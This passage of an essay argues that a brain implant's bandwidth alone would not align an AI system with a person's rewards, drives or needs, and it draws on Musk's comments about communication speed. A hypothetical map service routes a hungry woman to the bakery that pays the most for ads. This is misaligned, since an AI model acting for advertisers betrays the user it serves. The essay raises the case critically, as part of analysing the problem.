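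Each kind of tie would require a different link between a person and an AI system. The woman's rewards would shape the system's knowledge only if it learned from how things turned out for her. Her drives would select its actions only if her brain could start or stop its plans before it carried them out. Her needs would set its values only if it treated outcomes as good because they met those needs, and adjusted as the needs changed. An implant could transmit a lot of information without creating any of these links. For example, a map service could detect her hunger and still send her to the bakery that paid the most for advertising.

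Faster communication could still help a system that already aimed to serve her. Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people communicate less than one bit per second on average over a day, which makes it hard for a device to work out what they want. But he has also said, including to Wait But Why in 2017, that a faster interface wouldn't solve every problem. More information also wouldn't settle which of her motives the system should follow. If it detected her hunger during the hunger strike and ordered bread, it would serve one of her drives but defeat her purpose.
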